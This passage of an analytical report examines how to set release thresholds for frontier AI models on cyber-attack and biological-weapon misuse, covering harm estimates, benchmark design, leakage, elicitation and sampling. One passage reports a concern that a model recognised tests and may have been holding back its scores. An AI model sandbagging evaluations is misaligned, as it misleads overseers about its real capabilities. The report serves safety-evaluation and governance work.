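They compare these figures with the $1 billion amount in California's SB 53. As of June 2026, they conclude that public access to the most advanced models is above the acceptable range, even with ordinary safeguards, and that internal use is clearly below it. Vetted access could be acceptable if independent audits showed that the vetting works. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. The comparison is loose because the statute refers to damage from a single incident, while the calculation adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

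Anterola and colleagues rightly call their inputs illustrative. They chose the ten paths' figures to add up to $500 billion, so the figures are not independent evidence. They also guessed the factors for release conditions, and they count no benefit from defenders who use the same AI to find and repair flaws. When they multiply the chances of the separate phases of a corporate intrusion, they get an 8.4% chance of success, compared with 60% in the simulated network. They report this sevenfold gap as an open question.

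A more serious weakness for a release threshold is that the total depends very little on the test. About $50 billion of it comes from phishing, fraud and common malware, which don't require a model that can break into a company by itself. If Mythos Preview had failed all ten runs and the other inputs had stayed the same, the total would still have been $49.9 billion, and the $1 billion limit would have forbidden public release.

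The test matters much more if defenders fully offset the low-skilled crime. The remaining harm is then about $18.25 billion for a model that completes 6 of 10 attacks and $0.25 billion for one that completes none. By the same arithmetic, the added harm would reach $1 billion at a completion rate of about 2.5%.

The cut-off that Anterola and colleagues propose is close to this, but they don't derive it from the dollar figures. A model would trigger stronger safeguards once its success rate at completing the whole simulated attack, within a fixed computing budget, was above zero. They chose this point because no model had completed the attack before 2026, which makes it easier to defend than an exact percentage. They want the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't trigger the safeguards. However, with the type of interval they specify, a single success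 is enough to meet that condition.

They would add higher cut-offs for models that independently find software flaws or break into well-defended systems. The first cut-off can't distinguish between models that are all past it, and OpenAI's Astra is presumably far past it.

### Why there is no figure for biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues tried the same procedure on biological weapons and could not set a minimum threshold. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. An attacker has to complete all six, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given success at the earlier ones.

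Suppose an attack has four stages, and an attacker has a 50% chance of planning it correctly and a 10% chance of succeeding at each of three physical stages. The overall chance of success is 0.05%. A model that made the planning perfect would double this to 0.1%, the most that help with planning alone could achieve. A model that instead raised the chance at just one physical stage from 10% to 50% would increase the overall chance fivefold, to 0.25%. A threshold therefore needs to focus on the stages where attackers usually fail.

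Most existing tests measure the other stages. Some question sets on planning are now so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge, leading models score about 52% and human experts about 22%. All of these models would exceed a cut-off set at expert level, but their scores are weak evidence of whether they could help a novice complete the physical work.

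The product can also understate the risk if analysts assume only one way through each stage. An attacker who has two independent routes through a stage, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 19% chance of getting through it. Experts disagree about how many alternative routes exist. The physical stages may also become easier, because laboratory automation and AI tools for designing biological molecules are starting to remove some of the obstacles.

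Missing evidence is the main reason there is no threshold. Analysts can check an estimate about computer intrusions against decades of breach reports. But sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened in modern times, so although experts can estimate the formula's three terms and state how uncertain they are, they cannot check the estimates against real attacks. Anterola and colleagues found no single test that was still hard enough for current models, validated by several organisations and representative of the whole route.

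They instead describe what a threshold would look like once the evidence exists. A model would cross it if it raised the estimated chance of a successful attack by more than a factor fixed in advance, such as two, and the gains were concentrated at the physical stages. But the expert estimates for those stages are missing.

### Should a risk estimate decide a release?

Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, not to decide releases, because risk estimates are much less reliable than capability tests. There have been few incidents to learn from, and rare catastrophes are hard to estimate in any field. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them.

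They also worry that a company that may release a model only if the estimated harm is below a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate, and uncertain inputs make that easy. In the invented example with the $5 million limit, lowering the assumed number of attempts from 1,000 to 400 would reduce the added harm to $4 million and allow public release without any change in the test results. As one remedy, they suggest having different people estimate different steps of an attack, so that nobody can adjust an assumption to get the desired total.

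Two of the three made the same case to the US standards agency NIST, whose draft guidance told developers to compare risk estimates with risk thresholds when deciding whether to deploy a model. Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, replied that deployment should instead be allowed if the model lacks the dangerous capabilities or the developer has adequate protections in place. They add that most developers set their capability thresholds by a "somewhat unstructured process", in which they first describe threats, then define the thresholds using studies of uplift and some idea of acceptable risk.

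The counter-argument is that a capability threshold also accepts some risk, but without stating how much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that capability thresholds stand in for risk without expressing the likelihood or severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. Without such a statement, outsiders can't tell whether a company has accepted a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, or whether it is equally cautious about cyber attacks and biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues count this kind of comparison among the main advantages of risk thresholds.

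One might also object that an estimate too unreliable to decide a release is too unreliable to set a capability threshold. Proponents of the indirect route partly accept this, and would not set a threshold from the estimate alone. Developers would also draw on expert judgement and established principles of safe design. The indirect route still has an advantage because analysts can make the estimate before anyone knows how the model will score, so they can't adjust it to let that particular model through.

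A capability threshold can become outdated as attackers and defences change, so Koessler and colleagues would also allow a direct risk estimate at the time of release, as one consideration among several. If the estimate were above the limit, the company might have to inform its board or a regulator, or test the model further. They expect risk thresholds to play a larger part if the estimates improve. This is a realistic hope for cyber attacks, where new incidents keep adding data. For biological weapons, there may never be a comparable record, so capability thresholds are likely to remain the main tool.

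### Safety margins

A developer can set a threshold too high and release a dangerous model, or too low and withhold a harmless one. Koessler and colleagues recommend a wider margin of safety for more severe and irreversible harms, which favours lower thresholds for weapons that could kill many people. They give no formula for the size of this margin.

A developer can begin setting the margin by considering the uncertainty in the inputs. In the $5 million example, the threshold under public access was a 2.5% success rate. If a successful attack might cause $2 million in harm rather than $1 million, the same limit would allow a rise of only a quarter of a percentage point, so a cautious developer would set the threshold at 2.25%. It would then need to add margins for errors in the test and for improvements to the model after testing.

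METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the most capable ones, calls for two scores. The first is an early-warning threshold, below which the developer is confident that the model lacks the dangerous capability. The second is the developer's best estimate of what a model with the capability would score. The gap between them shows the developer's margin for error. To limit how much a model can improve unnoticed, the template also requires new tests every six months and whenever the model's effective training compute has grown fourfold since the last full evaluation. Effective training compute also counts gains from more efficient methods.

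### Conservative scores that trigger fuller testing

METR's template also lets smaller developers avoid estimating harm, at least at first. A developer runs a few cheap, mostly public benchmarks and compares the results with cut-offs set well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. If the model scores below every cut-off, the developer may treat it as safe from catastrophic misuse and continue to develop and release it. If any score reaches its cut-off, the developer must run the full testing programme and meet requirements for security and safeguards.

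The template leaves the cut-offs blank but lists reference scores. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts score 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and the older GPT-4o 57.4%. On another biology test, BioLP-Bench, the average expert scores 38.4%, o1 33% and GPT-4o 20%. If a developer set its ProtocolQA cut-off at 50%, a model that scored 45% would need no further biological tests, while one that scored 55% would go on to the fuller programme, which could include a laboratory trial with novices.

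The cut-offs are easier to defend than a dollar estimate because they only have to identify models that are clearly too weak to be dangerous. If a cut-off is too low, the developer does unnecessary testing. The approach still depends on a judgement that the models from early 2024 were not dangerous and that these benchmarks would detect a model that was. It also offers little to the leading companies, whose models exceeded such scores long ago. METR warns that the template's later stages may not be adequate for these companies.

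Once a model triggers the fuller programme, the burden of proof is on the developer. Testers try to show that the model fails rule-out tests even with the kind of effort a malicious user might make, including further training. A company committee and an outside organisation then decide which capabilities they can rule out. If they can't rule one out, the developer must add the required protections or halt development and deployment until it has done so.

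### Thresholds for specialised biological tools

Models trained specially on biological data, such as tools that design proteins or predict how viruses will mutate, don't qualify for the low-effort route in METR's template. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, malicious people could use such tools to engineer pathogens that evade immunity or cause pandemics. A trial with novices can detect some of a chatbot's effect, because a chatbot mainly helps by supplying information. But a design tool can change the pathogen itself, and its most dangerous user may be an expert who needs no help with basic laboratory work. A test score that would be reassuring for a chatbot may therefore mean little for a design tool.

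RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports that experts at a RAND workshop strongly supported rules linking a concrete trigger to a response chosen in advance. They also wanted specific, measurable signs of risk instead of broad hypothetical scenarios.

In December 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. They identify hazardous capabilities of biological tools, consider the risk threshold for each, and match the capabilities to policy responses. The scheme is meant for governments as well as companies, and some of the responses are preparations policymakers can make before a capability arrives. Lee and colleagues argue that no existing mechanism ties protections to specific advances in these tools, and that current rules do not allow a near-real-time response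 to a new hazard.

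## Which tasks and prompts should the test contain?

A test's questions and tasks should be based on the steps an attacker has to complete. For each step, the designer works out what the attacker must know or do, where people with the attacker's level of skill usually fail, and whether a model could help them there. The designer then writes harmless questions or tasks that need the same ability, and decides how many to include for each step. Prompts that check whether a model refuses belong in a separate set, since they measure safeguards rather than capability.

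OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a harmless substitute of this kind. OpenAI wanted to know how well a model can predict how a virus will evolve, an ability that could in a more advanced form help someone design a pathogen. The test used viruses that infect bacteria rather than people, which scientists had sequenced daily for 30 days. The model received the results one day at a time and had to predict which mutations would appear next.

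Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a full set of tests from May 2025. Anthropic then had two danger levels for weapons. The lower level covered help for people with basic technical training, and the higher level covered help for state programmes. The table lists the main written and computer-based tests.

| Ability | Items | Level | Line | Claude Opus 4 |
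|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of biological weapons | 33 written questions | Lower | Better than experts on 27 | 17 |
| Troubleshooting in virology | Questions with images | Lower | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the line |
| General laboratory biology | Four multiple-choice sets | Lower | Human level on all four | Reached on three |
| Multi-step planning and design in virology | Two long tasks | Lower | Below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts |
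| Computational analysis of pathogens | Six tasks with specialist software | Higher | Lower and upper bounds for each task | Clearly below the lower bound on four |
| Unusual biological engineering | Questions about harmless organisms | Higher | None, only a comparison with the previous model | About the same |

None of these items involves physical work in a laboratory. Anthropic also ran no tests of its own for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, although its threshold covered them. It relied on British and American government institutes for chemical risks and on a US nuclear agency for radiological and nuclear risks. Its own tests could therefore support a conclusion only about biology, and only about work that people do on paper or on a computer.

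The mix of items also affects the result. If a test has 80 knowledge questions and 20 on troubleshooting, a model that improves from 60% to 90% on the knowledge questions gains 24 points overall, even if it is no better at troubleshooting. Separate thresholds for each ability avoid this, but if a model has to reach all of them, it can fall short because of a skill that an attacker already has. Anthropic's threshold for general laboratory biology required human-level scores on all four sets, and Opus 4 missed it only because it was poor at reading figures.

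### What knowledge questions leave out

A test made up only of knowledge questions cannot show that a model gives people practical ability, because someone can know every step of a procedure and still lack the practice, materials or equipment to carry it out. Such a test can therefore only be used to rule out that ability when a model scores poorly.

Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight developers' biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Question sets that a computer can mark made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Three public sets were the most common, and they differ in how closely they reflect practical work.

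Ho and Berg thought many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy resembled a science quiz. Its designers had built it mainly for research on removing hazardous knowledge from models. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find an error that the question-writers inserted into a published laboratory procedure, whereas a real attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative. Its questions cover troubleshooting that people learn by working in a lab, and its writers tried to make the answers impossible to find online.

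Sceptics raise two objections that even a very good written test can't answer. They argue that building a biological weapon takes manual skill, which people learn only by doing the work, and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg think both objections have some force but may be overstated. Virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory. Anthropic was unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theory, and wrote that it did not know how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the real world.

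Ho and Berg concluded that the tests made it plausible that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but gave no strong evidence that they could. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Opus 4. This is consistent with how rule-out tests work. Anthropic added the protections because it could no longer show that the model was harmless, which is a much weaker claim than saying the model was dangerous.

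Later models have widened the gap between the two kinds of evidence. In April 2026, SecureBio, the non-profit that created the virology test, found that a pre-release model outscored all its human experts on biology questions. The model's results on tasks it had to carry out with software were strong but less conclusive. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review that draws on hundreds of papers, addresses this gap. It distinguishes benchmark scores from estimates of real-world risk, and examines how far apart they are and what work would connect them.

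A developer shouldn't base a release threshold on claims that the test items can't support. It can reasonably set a rule that a score above the expert average on troubleshooting questions triggers further tests or stronger protections, but that score doesn't show that novices could do the laboratory work.

### What must stay fixed

Before running the model on any of the items, the developer has to fix the list and decide which items to publish and which to keep private. Public items let outsiders judge the quality of the questions and compare models from different companies, which Ho and Berg found they could rarely do with private tests. But public questions and their answers can end up in a model's training data, so the test also needs a private part as a check. The developer must state in the rule which part counts towards the cut-off. Otherwise it could use the public score for one model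 and the private score for the next.

Outsiders often can't tell whether two reports refer to the same test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from the spring of 2025 with STREAM, the proposed reporting standard. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of longer questions on biological risk. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test.

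The wording and format of the questions can change the score as much as the subject does. Anthropic used the hardest version of the virology test, in which a model must select all the true statements and none of the false ones. If a question has five statements and a model judges each correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, it gets the whole question right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). ProtocolQA has both a multiple-choice form and an open-ended form from OpenAI. Claude Opus 4 matched or beat the human score on the multiple-choice form in 2025, while the much newer GPT-6 Sol got only 44.4% on the open-ended form in 2026, so the same cut-off would mean something quite different on each.

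The developer must also list the tools the model can use, such as web search, a programming environment or specialist biological software. For its knowledge tests, Anthropic gave Claude search and research tools, but ran the four general biology sets without search or bioinformatics tools. Either choice can be sensible, because search brings the test closer to what a real user could do but also lets the model look up answers that the designer meant it to work out.

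A cut-off at "expert level" depends on which experts took the test and under what conditions. The virologists who averaged 22.1% had internet access and answered questions in their own areas of expertise. For the 33 knowledge questions, Anthropic used answers that three groups gave in the summer of 2024: people with science degrees, people with degrees in the relevant field, and people with doctorates in it. The cut-off would probably have been much easier to cross if Anthropic had compared the model with the first group instead of the third. No human group answered the questions on unusual biological engineering, and SecureBio's researchers guessed that experts would score about 10%.

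Finally, the developer needs a rule for replacing a faulty question, such as one with a wrong answer key. Anthropic's threshold of 27 out of 33 was the smallest score above 80%. If three questions had turned out to be faulty, a threshold of 27 would have required 90% of the remaining 30, while keeping the threshold just above 80% would have lowered it to 25. A simple rule is to remove the faulty question for every model and human group, add the next question from a reserve list whose order the developer fixed in advance, and recalculate all the scores.

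### Saturation, unreliable grading and leakage

Three of the Claude 4 tests show how a test set can fail even when its threshold is fixed in advance. The virology test was saturated, meaning that models scored too high for it to help with the decision. Anthropic had set the threshold at 22.1%, the experts' score, but Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model released with weaker protections, was already above it. Anthropic could therefore learn little from Opus 4's even higher score. By December 2026, OpenAI's newest model scored about 61%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

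A saturated rule-out test can't rule anything out, but a model that crosses its threshold still triggers whatever consequence the rule set for crossing it. The weaker alternative is to compare each model with the one before it. Anthropic did this with the questions on unusual biological engineering. Opus 4 averaged 45% and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 41%, which Anthropic took as weak evidence against a large jump in ability. It did not treat the result as a strong reason to rule out the higher danger level, because it warned that such comparisons risk the ratcheting problem, which it called a "frog-boiling effect".

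Outside experts graded the answers to the 33 knowledge questions by hand, using a separate marking scheme for each question, and Anthropic considered the scores unreliable. Opus 4 beat the human experts on 17 questions, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. It scored the same as Claude Sonnet 4, although Opus 4 was clearly the more capable model on other tests, so this test was evidently poor at telling models apart. Opus 4 was still ten questions short of the threshold, and the graders would have had to make many errors in the same direction to change the outcome. A score of 25 or 26 would have been much harder to interpret because a few grading errors could have changed the outcome.

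Automatic marking has its own errors. For one of its 2026 biology tests, a set of 550 DNA design tasks, OpenAI used another program's predictions as the answer key, so a model could raise its score by learning to reproduce that program's mistakes. In a cyber security test on finding flaws in web-browser software, OpenAI found that the public grading program couldn't reliably detect whether a model had found the intended flaw. OpenAI added a second AI agent to check the answers and reported the improvement to the test's maintainers.

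Leakage is when a model gets answers or hints by a route the designer did not intend. Anthropic built its six computational tasks with the company Faculty.ai to test whether a model could analyse pathogens using tools and multi-step reasoning. On one task, half of the outputs from Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were above the lower bound, and on another a substantial number were. Anthropic then noticed that models could score very highly on some of the tasks by searching the literature or recalling what they had learned in training. It discounted such results because the threat concerned new pathogens, for which there would be nothing to look up. It concluded that both models were still far from being dangerous in this way.

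That was a reasonable judgement, but Anthropic made it after seeing scores above the lower bound. Leakage usually makes a model look more capable than it is, so a developer who wants to release has an incentive to find it. A rule written in advance could prevent suspected leakage from cancelling a high score by itself. The developer would first have to test the model on new items that cannot have leaked, and keep the protections in place until it had the results.

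OpenAI took roughly this course with ExploitBench, the cyber test on which Astra scored 100% and GPT-6 Sol 81.7%. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but recalled a different one and used that to break in. In response, OpenAI assembled a newer set of flaws, all made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded on these 31.5% of the time and Sol 5.5%. Leakage can't account for the whole drop, because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, while the figures for the new set count only complete successes. But the new results confirmed that Astra could exploit flaws it had never encountered.

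Hints can also leak through the software around a question. In an older OpenAI test, a model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target. The model wasn't supposed to know that only one would, but some versions worked this out from a label in the test's software that contained "single_true". A model that knew this and guessed at random would be right 20% of the time, and OpenAI's cut-off was 30%.

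### The test sets of 2026

OpenAI gives cut-offs for eight biology tests in the GPT-6 Astra report. Four of the tests inform its High level, and the other four inform its Critical level. The scores below are for GPT-6 Sol, for which results on all eight tests have been published.

| Test | Level | Cut-off | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting with images | High | 31% | 50.6% |
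| ProtocolQA, open-ended | High | 54% | 44.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | High | 80% | 79.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench | High | 36.4% | 45.3% |
| Predicting how virus shells package | Critical | 0.600 | 0.534 |
| Predicting protein function | Critical | 0.60 | 0.273 |
| Predicting entry of a virus into cells | Critical | 0.75 | 0.463 |
| Predicting virus evolution in bacteria | Critical | 9.40 or lower | 12.9 |

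The Critical tests require a model to predict or analyse experimental results with the help of software, whereas the question sets of 2025 tested recall of facts. The Critical tests still involve no laboratory work, and their cut-offs are less settled. OpenAI describes the cut-offs for the last two tests as preliminary and difficult to set. It based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for virus evolution it also used a statistical baseline drawn from earlier data.

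The newest test sets have no cut-offs yet. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, lists tests that inform the High and Critical levels separately from "additional informational assessments". Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) highlights three new tests, all of which OpenAI calls exploratory. In one, Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. In another, EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, and OpenAI grades their accuracy and novelty separately.

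The third test, by Sequitur Research, comes closest to practical work. The model has to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms. It designs the experiment, operates the instruments, recovers from mistakes and interprets the data without further guidance. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift on this test, and Turner reports none for the other two. The simulation also assumes an advanced, well-equipped facility, so even after a high score, one could still object that most attackers lack such a facility.

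Unpublished results protect Bio-Probe against leakage, but only until the academics publish them. With just 21 results, a few unusual experiments could also change the score substantially.

In computer security, OpenAI also relies on new or private material. SRE-Bench contains 262 privately developed compiled programs, and the model has to work out what each one does without seeing the source code. Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges, all but one involving previously unknown flaws. Astra solved 10 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, solved one. OpenAI gives no cut-off for either test, or for the four other automated cyber tests in the Astra report. Private tests can still be saturated. Astra solved 99.2% of SRE-Bench within four attempts the first time the test appeared in OpenAI's reports.

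Harder items don't help if a model recognises a test and behaves differently as a result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, while its scores on the High biology tests fell slightly, and worries that the model may be holding back. It's impossible to tell from the scores alone, but the possibility is a reason to write prompts that resemble ordinary work.

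### Replacing a test without moving the line

A saturated test needs a harder successor, but switching tests can unintentionally weaken the rule. Suppose experts average 40% on the old test, the cut-off is 40%, and a new model scores 45%. The developer then switches to a harder test on which the experts average 25% and the model scores 28%. If the cut-off stays at 40%, the model that exceeded it on the old test now falls below it. To keep the rule equally strict, the developer has to lower the cut-off to 25%, the experts' average on the new test.

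The safest way to find the matching score is to give both tests to the same people and to several older models before testing the new model. Scores at the top of the range are not enough. SecureBio has written a second version of its virology test that makes shortcuts harder, and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the old version and 57.7% on the new one. This suggests that the two are about equally hard for a very strong model, but 22.1% may not mean the same on both, since a weaker model might have depended more on the shortcuts. SecureBio could check this with models that score near the old line. If every current model scores 100% on the old test, only human scores or older models can be used to match scores between the two.

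When and why a developer replaces a test also matter. In the Astra report, OpenAI retired two older biology tests: the protein-binding test with the leaked label and the DNA design test with the unreliable answer key. It had been working on the replacements before it began testing Astra, explained what was wrong with the old tests, and still published Astra's scores on them. Astra scored far below both old cut-offs (0% against 30% and 11.3% against 90%) and below the cut-offs on all four new tests, so the switch did not change its outcome. However, OpenAI did not show that the new cut-offs represent the same level of danger as the old ones, which would be hard to do with such different tasks.

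If the old cut-off cannot be converted to a score on the new test, the developer can keep the protections on any model that crossed the old cut-off, and on any stronger successor, until the new test has its own cut-off and the model scores below it. OpenAI could add the exploratory tests in the GPT-6.2 report to a release threshold in this way. It would use the first results to learn how hard the tests are, set a cut-off, and apply it only from the next model onwards.

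## How hard should testers try, and how many answers should they sample?

A model can score very differently on the same tasks, depending on how hard testers work to get good answers from it. In 2024, Google researchers raised a model's score on one class of Meta's cyber security tests from 5% to 100% with fairly basic techniques.

Testers call this work elicitation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the aim as a score that reflects what a motivated bad actor could probably get out of the model with a comparable amount of effort. Testers can always improve their elicitation further, so the work has no natural end. They could do more than any attacker would, but Google DeepMind considers this probably too conservative and leaves open how much effort is appropriate. Whoever sets a release threshold has to decide on that amount before testing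 starts.

### What testers do to raise the score

Testers first choose which version of the model to examine. For Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic tested several snapshots from different points in training, some with safety training and some without. Some snapshots did better in biology and others in cyber security, so Anthropic gave its decision-makers the scores from all the snapshots, not just the one it meant to release.

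Testers also have to deal with refusals. GPT-6 Astra refused so many questions on one of OpenAI's biology tests that it scored 63.33% if refusals counted as failures and 90% if they counted as successes. The cut-off was 80%. On a test of 60 questions, those scores equal 38 and 54 correct answers, and the model's real ability lies in between. OpenAI used the higher score as a cautious upper bound. A helpful-only model would attempt the questions, which would narrow the range.

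Two models that refuse equally often can differ greatly in ability. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) asked four models 39 dangerous chemistry questions in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with only 10–15% of them. On multiple-choice questions mild enough that the models hardly ever refused, o1 scored at least 70% and Gemini about 45%. If the release threshold were 60% on the multiple-choice questions, Gemini might be safe even as open weights, while o1 would be safe only behind reliable safeguards. A developer that tested only the versions that refuse would have missed this difference.

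Testers then write prompts, study where the model fails and revise them. They also give the model tools, such as a programming environment, and software that helps it keep notes or check its work. Skipping these steps makes a capable model look harmless, and Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its own tests had this shortcoming. A developer can check for the problem by running the same software on a public test for which other groups have published good scores. If the developer's score is much lower, its elicitation is probably weak.

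Testers can also train the model further on similar tasks. This matters most for models with open weights, since anyone who downloads one can do the same. The two remaining settings, the amount of computation and the number of attempts, are easy to state as numbers, and either one alone can determine the result.

### How much computation?

Testers usually cap how many tokens (words or fragments of words) a model may use on a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular raised this cap on their private cyber security tests. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold.

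Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low token cap cuts off the most dangerous ones first. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. Anterola and colleagues' proposed rule requires stronger safeguards once a model completes a whole simulated attack. With a cap of 10 million tokens, no model would have completed the attack, so the rule would never have applied.

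The right computing budget varies between tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more computation than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 12 percentage points. On a medical test, going from 16,000 to 10 million added 0.3 points. Two software engineering tests gained only 0.3 and 1.3 points, but their usual budgets were already in the millions. None of these tests covers biological weapons, and the gains on the expert and medical questions were very different, so a developer would have to try several budgets on its own biology questions.

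AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget", which testers would find by raising the token cap until the model stops solving new tasks. If the score is still rising when the test ends, it is only a lower bound. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high when the budget is so small that nearly every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to hopeless attempts. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible one for a criminal who wants value for money. A government that cares little about cost might spend much more, so a threshold meant to cover state attackers should use a higher budget.

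Cost is a weak reason to set a low token cap, at least in cyber security. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and each cost less than $60. At the average price, running a set of 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,600. A low cap is more useful for comparing models over time. AISI uses 2.5 million tokens for this because, without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that it can't estimate the length of task they can handle. A developer can run the tests with a low cap to track progress and with a high cap to decide the release.

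### How the number of attempts changes the score

Suppose a model has probability *p* of solving a task on one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Over a whole test, pass@k is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The table shows how quickly pass@k grows with *k* when every task has the same *p*.

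| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 30 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 79% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts scores below a 50% cut-off when the number of attempts, *k*, is 13 and above it when *k* is 14, so whether it passes depends on the choice of *k* alone. A developer that has recorded 30 answers to each question can calculate the score for any smaller *k*, so it must fix *k* before it sees the answers.

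The average score doesn't determine pass@k, because tasks differ in difficulty. A model that always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest also averages 5%, but its pass@30 is still 5%. More attempts can't make up for a low token budget. Thirty attempts at The Last Ones with 1 million tokens each would all have failed, though together they would have used as much computation as one attempt with 30 million.

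Testers who want to rule out a rare success need many attempts. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, five attempts will all fail 77% of the time, and it takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If the model solves it 1% of the time, it takes 299. Running that many attempts at a long task is expensive, but a developer that runs only five shouldn't treat their failure as evidence that the model can't do the task.

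### Average score or best score?

Anthropic sampled 30 answers to each of its questions on unusual biological engineering and found that the answers varied widely in quality.

| Model | Average score | Best of 30 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

Anthropic used the average. It argued that the answers are hard to verify, so an attacker who received 30 of them wouldn't know which one was right. If the test had included a threshold of 0.6, this choice would have decided the result for both models.

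The argument is correct for an attacker who can't tell good answers from bad ones at all. This attacker might as well pick an answer at random, and a random answer is worth the average. An experiment by McFadyen and colleagues gives this some support. They let models submit answers repeatedly, and in one condition the models received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even 9.3 points is more than a user without an answer key would gain, because they gave credit if any of the submissions was right. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most of the tests.

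But most attackers can do better than picking at random. They could ask the same model or a second one to compare the answers, or pick the answer that comes up most often. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that a language model choosing among the answers could recover much of the gap on some tests. If it recovered half the gap in Anthropic's case, Opus 4's score would rise from 0.45 to 0.63. Someone with relevant training might recover more.

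This matters more for a plan with several steps. If an attacker gets each of five steps right with probability 0.45, the whole plan is right 2% of the time, compared with 35% if the probability is 0.81. A modest ability to recognise good answers could therefore make a large difference, although these figures treat the scores as probabilities and the steps as independent.

Anthropic was right to reject the best-of-30 score as a measure of what an attacker would get, but the average understates it. When answers are hard to check, a better measure is the score of the answer that a model selects from the 30. Testers can calculate this from answers they already have, and the rule would name the selecting model and its prompt in advance. Comparing this score with the average and the best score would show how much the selection step contributes.

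In cyber security, the best score is usually the right measure, because an attacker finds out at once whether an attack on a piece of software has worked. AISI likewise finds that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. At $10 per run, someone with $1,000 can make 100 attempts, which turns a 5% chance of success per attempt into a 99% chance overall. The rule could set *k* by dividing the budget of the attacker it is meant to cover by the price of an attempt. *k* may need to be lower for attacks on a live network, since each failure could alert the defenders.

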